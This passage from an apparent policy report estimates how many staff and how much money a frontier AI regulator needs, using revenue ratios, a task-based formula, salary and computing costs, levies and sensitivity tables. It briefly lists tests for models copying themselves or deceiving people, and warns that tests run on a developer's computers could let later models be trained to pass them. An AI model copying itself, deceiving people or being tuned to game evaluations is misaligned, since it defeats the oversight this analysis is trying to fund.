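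| UK AI Security Institute | None; tests models | About 250 | About 90 | £100 million at launch; another £120 million announced in October 2026 | Developers that cooperate |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None; tests models | – | – | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024 | Developers that cooperate |
| New York: Department of Financial Services office and attorney general | Collect reports; sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million | – | – | – | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
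| California: Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Collect reports; sue for up to $1 million per violation | – | – | – | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |

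## Estimating the staff and budget an AI regulator needs

The EU's AI Office has 72 people in its compliance and safety teams. Whether that is too few depends on how much work developers create for them. One way to estimate the staff needed is to take the staff numbers of other regulators and scale them to the AI industry. Another is to list an AI regulator's tasks and add up the time they take.

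### Published proposals

Most proposals concern the EU. In December 2024 the AI Office had about 85 staff, around 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act. Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, called for more than 200 people in the compliance and safety teams by the end of 2025 in *Getting serious about AI rules*. Voss noted that the Commission had promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act and that the UK institute already had more than 150. These comparisons show how many staff governments were willing to fund, which may differ from how many the work requires.

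The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice proposed 200 people for the whole AI Act, including 100 in the safety team, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. A report by the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. Germany's draft law would give its national authority 100 people, although national authorities also have to run supervised testing schemes for AI systems and help companies comply.

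The European Commission has also published a staffing estimate, but for different work. In November 2025 it proposed that the AI Office oversee many more AI products, including those whose maker also built the underlying model. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimated that the extra work would require 53 full-time equivalents. The office would hire 38 people and move 15 from other tasks, even though its staff were already fully occupied.

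That law has taken effect, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office therefore has the extra work whether or not it gets the 38 posts. Even if it does, the Commission's estimate implies that the new staff will spend all their time on the new products, leaving none for closer scrutiny of frontier models.

| Proposal | Staff | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
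| Voss | More than 200 by the end of 2025 | The AI Office's compliance and safety teams |
| Drafters of the code of practice | 200, including 100 in the safety team | The whole AI Act at EU level |
| Pour Demain | At least 160 by 2030 | General-purpose models in the EU |
| German draft law | 100 | Germany's national authority |
| European Commission | 53 | Only the products added to the AI Office's work |

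### Scaling by revenue

The most detailed published estimate comes from Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They counted the people who do audit work at several US regulators and divided each number by the revenue of the industry it regulates. They then multiplied each ratio by $25 billion, their figure for the revenue of the US advanced AI industry. The last column of the table shows the results for twice that revenue.

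| US regime | Audit staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff for a $25 billion AI industry | Staff for a $50 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | About 40 | 67 | 1,250–2,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| Aviation | About 1,800 | 29 | 600–900 | 1,200–1,800 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 6.5 | 100–200 | 200–400 |
| Credit ratings of securities | About 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 | Under 60 |

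Stein and colleagues think advanced AI resembles the industries at the top of the table, where the risks are serious and a few firms dominate. They conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU may need hundreds of auditors.

The weakness of this method is that revenue can grow without creating more work for inspectors. If the same developers sell twice as much of the same models, the aviation figure rises from 600–900 people to 1,200–1,800, with no new firm to inspect or model to test. The regulator would need that many people just for the developer in the earlier examples, which has revenue of $50 billion, and 12,000 to 18,000 for ten developers of that size. Higher sales may bring more incidents to investigate, but testing a model takes about as long whether it earns $1 billion or $10 billion. Stein and colleagues warn that the demand for audits may not follow the size of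 the industry.

The ratios also depend heavily on how the industry is defined. For nuclear cybersecurity, Stein and colleagues divided the number of staff by what nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity, which is less than $1 billion a year. Dividing by the plants' electricity revenue would give a far lower ratio. Some of the staff counts are also rough. When an agency did not publish how many people did audits, Stein and colleagues often assumed that its staff split their time equally among the tasks it listed.

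### An estimate from tasks

A regulator's work depends more directly on the number of firms it follows, the models it reviews and the cases it pursues. This suggests a simple formula:

staff = (firms × permanent team + major releases a year × person-years per review + open investigations × case team) × 1.25

The permanent team follows one developer all year. A review checks the safety evidence for one new model. A case team handles one suspected violation, from the first request for documents to the decision. The last term adds 25 percent for managers, recruitment, computer security and other support.

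| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Permanent team per firm | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Major releases a year | 12 | 25 | 60 |
| Person-years per review | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Open investigations | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Case team | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total staff** | **48** | **177** | **725** |

In the central case, the permanent teams need 80 people, the reviews 37.5 and the investigations 24. That makes 141.5, or 177 with management and support.

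These inputs are illustrative, though some are based on practice. There are about ten frontier developers. A team of eight is larger than the pair of resident inspectors at a nuclear plant and much smaller than the 65 examiners that one regulator had at JPMorgan Chase. METR and Apollo Research each have six people working inside a developer. Twenty-five releases a year would mean two or three from each developer. Four open investigations would be two more than the European Commission is reportedly preparing, one each against OpenAI and Anthropic.

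The central estimate lies between Pour Demain's figure of 160 and the 200 that Voss and the drafters of the code wanted. This agreement only weakly supports the estimate, because equally reasonable inputs could have given 120 or 250.

The formula also leaves out the work of overseeing companies with lighter duties, which need some attention in the EU. Transformer counted 27 companies that had signed the code of practice by mid-September 2025. If ten of them were frontier developers and each of the other 17 took up one person's time, the agency would need 21 more people, including support staff. The formula leaves out litigation too. If each investigation lasts two years and the litigation another three, an agency with four open investigations will eventually have six cases in court. At three lawyers per case, it would need another 22 or 23 people, including support staff. These additions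 raise the central estimate from 177 to about 220.

### How long it takes to review a model

The best source on the time needed per review is a survey by Stein and colleagues of eleven specialists from AI developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits. For each step in an audit of one new or substantially updated model, it gives a range for the number of people and weeks required if the risks turn out to be high.

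Added together, the steps come to between 4.5 and 38 person-years per model, far more than the 1.5 in the central case. Four kinds of test account for most of the total:

- attempts by experts to get dangerous knowledge out of the model
- tests for dangerous behavior, such as copying itself or deceiving people
- studies of how people use it
- studies of its effects on society

Each of these would take 10 to 100 people a month. The top of the range is probably too high, because it applies only if every step takes the longest time the specialists thought plausible. The estimates date from the first half of 2024, and models and testing tools have changed a great deal since.

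The central case is much lower because it assumes that the developer or a private auditor runs most of the tests and the regulator judges the results. In the survey, judging the evidence takes a total of 0.4 to 2 person-years per model, so an allowance of 1.5 leaves some time to repeat the most important tests.

If the regulator ran every audit itself, audits would dominate its staffing. At 4.5 person-years each, 25 audits would raise the total from 177 people to 271. At 38 person-years each, the total would be about 1,300. The division of work between public and private testers may therefore be the most important choice in the agency's design.

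Requiring developers to get permission would also take more staff. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system modeled on US aircraft certification. Above a certain amount of computing power, a developer would need approval before training a model and again before releasing it, and the regulator would monitor the training. An understaffed agency that only inspects would miss more violations, while one that has to give permission would delay releases. Those delays would give developers a reason to lobby for a larger agency, although they might lobby for weaker tests instead.

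The formula gives only an average for the year, but staffing also depends on review deadlines. *Certified Safe* says that a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, which later amendments extended to 180. A review of 1.5 person-years would occupy three people for 180 days or nine people for 60. With 25 releases spread evenly over the year and 60-day reviews, about four reviews would be under way at once, enough to keep the 37.5 reviewers busy. If eight models came out in the same two months, the agency would need 73 reviewers to meet the same deadline. Developers often respond to one another's releases, so the agency should be able to borrow staff from its permanent teams or bring in outside experts at short notice.

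### Engineers, lawyers and support staff

The central estimate can be broken down by assigning people to each task. The table assumes that a permanent team of eight has six technical specialists, a lawyer and an analyst, and that a case team of six has two technical specialists, three lawyers and a case handler.

| Task | Technical | Legal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent teams | 60 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
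| Model reviews | 35 | 0 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| Investigations | 8 | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| Management and support | 0 | 0 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| **Total** | **103** | **22** | **52** | **177** |

Technical specialists make up 73 percent of the staff outside management and support, compared with the 70 to 90 percent that Stein and colleagues estimate for audit staff in aviation and medical devices. The 73 percent includes experts in cybersecurity and biology as well as machine learning, because developers test for dangers that go beyond computer science.

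The number of lawyers is harder to estimate. Stein and colleagues reproduce figures from the legal scholar Rory Van Loo that compare how many lawyers and how many monitors of firms work at US agencies. Monitors make up 98 percent of the two groups combined at the Food and Drug Administration and 93 percent at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but only 60 percent at the EPA and 53 percent at the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the 103 technical specialists count as monitors, the figure for the AI regulator would be 82 percent.

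An agency that can block a product or demand changes directly may need fewer lawyers than one that has to win a case each time. An AI regulator that relies mainly on fines will therefore probably need more than 22 lawyers, especially once its early cases reach the courts.

### The yearly budget

In its plans for new staff, the Commission budgeted about €101,000 a year for each contract or seconded worker and €188,000 for each official. Including other expenses, the 53 posts would cost €7.7 million in 2027, or about €146,000 each. At that price, the 177 people in the central estimate would cost about €26 million a year.

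It might be impossible to hire the right people at that price. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical staff:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, with some above $724,000 |

The METR range covers technical roles such as research engineer. None of the figures includes company shares or the EU's tax advantage.

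An agency that wants to compete for staff with METR, but not with the developers, could reasonably budget an average of $300,000 per person, though this figure is a judgment. It allows $380,000 for each technical specialist and $190,000 for everyone else, including pensions, offices and equipment. A government that kept to normal public salaries would budget much less but might leave many posts empty.

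Testing also takes computing power. Suppose testers give each new model 500 tasks, let it attempt each one ten times, and spend $100 per attempt. That comes to $500,000 per model, or $12.5 million a year for 25 models. These numbers are invented, and the cost of an attempt could vary enormously. If the tasks were long and each attempt cost $1,000, the yearly total would be $125 million, more than twice the cost of the staff.

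Testing a model too cheaply can make it seem safer than it is. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research by the UK institute in which AI systems completed more cybersecurity tasks when testers gave them a larger computing budget. A regulator that spent only a few dollars on each attempt might conclude that a model could not carry out an attack, when a well-funded criminal could get it to do so.

The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, but Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unclear how the AI Office will get the computing power it needs. They also warn that using commercial cloud services could be a security problem, because tests may involve sensitive data and powerful models. A law could require developers to let the regulator use their models for free, which would remove much of the cost. But if the tests ran on the developer's own computers, the developer might see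 the questions and train later models to pass.

| Yearly cost | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at $300,000 each | $14 million | $53 million | $218 million |
| Computing at $500,000 per release | $6 million | $12.5 million | $30 million |
| **Total** | **$20 million** | **$66 million** | **$248 million** |
| Share of one developer's revenue of $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.13% | 0.5% |

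The regulator's annual budget of $66 million is less than half a day's revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year. It is also less than the $83 million that the developer in the earlier example could earn by cutting short one safety evaluation. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a government that wants such an agency, and a shortage of suitable people may be a greater one.

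### Funding by levy

Stein and colleagues recommend paying for public testing bodies and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. The Commission's plan for its 53 posts includes no fees. For 2027, the Commission intends to take most of the money from the EU's spending on AI, so the regulator would compete for funds with programs that promote the technology.

A levy on developers could avoid that competition, but its design matters. Suppose ten developers with combined revenue of $150 billion have to cover a $66 million budget.

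| Type of levy | Developer with revenue of $50 billion | Developer with revenue of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | $6.6 million, or 0.01% of revenue | $6.6 million, or 1.3% of revenue |
| Share of revenue | $22 million, or 0.04% of revenue | $220,000, or 0.04% of revenue |

Equal payments would hardly affect the larger developer but could discourage the smaller one from entering the market. A fee for each model reviewed, about $2.6 million in this example, would follow the regulator's workload more closely. But it would give developers a reason to describe a major release as a minor update.

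A levy based on revenue seems the best of these options, provided that the legislature sets the agency's budget first and then divides the cost among developers. Under a fixed percentage, the agency's budget would double whenever sales did, repeating the mistake of scaling its staff by revenue. The agency would also lose a third of its money if the largest developer left the market.

Being paid by the industry could threaten the agency's independence, as it did for the auditors in Gujarat. That danger is much smaller when the law fixes each payment and developers cannot choose another regulator. Fines would be a worse source of money because they arrive irregularly, and an agency that depended on them would gain from the violations it was supposed to prevent.

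### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from its low to its high value and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Total staff at the low value | Total staff at the high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms (6 to 20) | 137 | 277 | 140 |
| Permanent team (4 to 15) | 127 | 264 | 137 |
| Major releases (12 to 60) | 153 | 243 | 90 |
| Person-years per review (0.5 to 3) | 146 | 224 | 78 |
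| Open investigations (2 to 10) | 162 | 222 | 60 |
| Case team (4 to 10) | 167 | 197 | 30 |

Within these ranges, the number of firms and the size of the permanent team assigned to each have the largest effect on the estimate. Lawmakers partly control the number of firms through the legal threshold for the heaviest duties. If they lowered it enough to bring in ten more developers, the agency would need 100 more people just for permanent teams and their support. The agency could limit this increase by assigning full teams only to the developers with the most capable models.

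The ranking holds only if the regulator leaves most testing to others. If it did most testing itself, the specialists' range of 4.5 to 38 person-years per review would change the total by more than 1,000 people, making staff time per review by far the most important input. This input is also among the easiest to improve, because the agency could record the staff time its first ten reviews took and replace the guess with a measured value.

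The extreme scenarios in the table are less likely than they may appear, because all six inputs would have to be at their lowest or all at their highest at once. But some inputs tend to rise together. More developers would probably mean more releases and more investigations, so a government should not treat the high scenario as impossible.

### Savings from private audits and AI tools

Private audits would save little in the central case, which already assumes that others run most of the tests. If private auditors also judged the evidence, and the agency repeated a fifth of their work and used five people to accredit and supervise them, its reviews would take 12.5 people instead of 37.5. With the matching reduction in support staff, the agency would need 146 people in total instead of 177.

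The saving is larger if the agency would otherwise run full audits itself. At 4.5 person-years per audit, the same arrangement would reduce the total from 271 people to 164. Both savings depend on honest auditors. If the agency did not trust them and had to repeat all their work, it would need more staff than if it had done the reviews itself.

AI tools might save a similar amount. If a tool shortened both reviews and investigations by 30 percent, as in the earlier example, the agency would need about 23 fewer people. If it also reduced the permanent teams' work by 30 percent, the agency would need 53 fewer, before counting the time needed to check the tool's mistakes. But reviews may take longer as models become harder to monitor. If each took 50 percent longer, the agency would need 23 more people, which would cancel out the smaller saving. The prospect of better tools later is therefore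 not a good reason for a government to reduce its hiring plans now.

### If half the posts stay empty

An agency that could fill only half of its 177 posts would have about 88 people, or 71 after setting aside a fifth for management and support. Four open investigations would occupy 24 of them, and the agency could hardly abandon those. If it also reviewed every major release, it would have only nine people left to follow ten developers.

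Alternatively, it could keep three people on each developer and use the remaining 17 to review 11 of the 25 releases. Neither choice is good, but following every developer with a small team seems safer. The teams could use what they learned during the year to choose which releases to review, while an agency without permanent teams would have to rely mostly on the developers' own descriptions.

The vacancies would probably not be spread evenly, because lawyers and administrators are easier to hire than engineers. If half the technical posts were empty and all the others were filled, the agency would have about 125 people and be 71 percent staffed, but it would have only half the people it needs to judge whether a safety test is sound. A legislature should therefore ask for vacancy figures by skill as well as in total.

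Higher pay might be cheaper than leaving posts empty. Paying each of the 103 technical specialists another $100,000 would cost $10.3 million a year, or 16 percent of the central budget. That might not fill the posts, since slow hiring and nationality rules also put candidates off.

Even with enough money, a regulator takes time to grow. If the AI Office's compliance and safety teams added as many people a year as the whole office did up to July 2026, they would need more than four years to go from 72 people to 177. The UK institute grew faster under different rules. In the meantime, the office could borrow experts from national authorities or the UK institute, much as US regulators sent 250 people to the troubled thrift district in 1986.

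### The evidence behind each input

| Input | Central value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10 | An approximate count |
| Permanent team | 8 | The practice of bank and nuclear regulators and private evaluators, adjusted by judgment |
| Major releases | 25 | Judgment, until a law defines a major release |
| Person-years per review | 1.5 | A survey of eleven specialists and a judgment about who runs the tests |
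| Open investigations | 4 | Judgment, and a choice about how strictly to enforce |
| Case team | 6 | Judgment |
| Management and support | 25% | Judgment |
| Cost per person | $300,000 | Published salaries and a judgment about other costs |

None of these values comes from causal evidence, though causal studies support some of the agency's features. Banks that received more supervisory hours had steadier earnings, Indonesian firms paid much more tax when each tax officer oversaw fewer firms, and thrifts took more risks when their supervisors left. Those results are good reasons to have permanent teams and avoid sudden losses of staff, but they can't show whether a team of eight would influence an AI developer more than a team of four.

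### Why staffing does not predict compliance

The formula estimates how many people the listed work requires. Estimating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many violations those people would detect and prove, how large the fines would be, and how much developers would gain by breaking the rules. Nobody has measured any of these for frontier AI.

The same staff could produce full compliance or none, depending on the missing numbers. Suppose 177 people give the agency a 25 percent chance of detecting and proving a violation. In the earlier example, a developer that could gain $83 million would comply if it expected to pay a quarter of the maximum EU fine, because deterring it would require only a 22 percent chance. If it expected to pay a tenth of the maximum, deterring it would require a 56 percent chance, so it would not comply.

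An average compliance rate would tell a regulator little when there are only a few AI developers. With ten developers, one company's decision changes the rate by 10 percentage points. The rate also doesn't show which company broke the rules, and one violation by the developer of the most capable model could be more dangerous than several by the others.

A government can still estimate how effective the agency would have to be to justify its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 percent chance of an AI accident causing $100 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Leaving aside what developers spend to comply, a $66 million agency would pay for itself if it reduced that chance by 6.6 percent, from 1 percent to about 0.93 percent. If the yearly chance were only 0.1 percent, the agency would have to reduce it by 66 percent. The case for the central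 budget therefore depends at least as much on how likely a disaster is as on how well the inspectors work.
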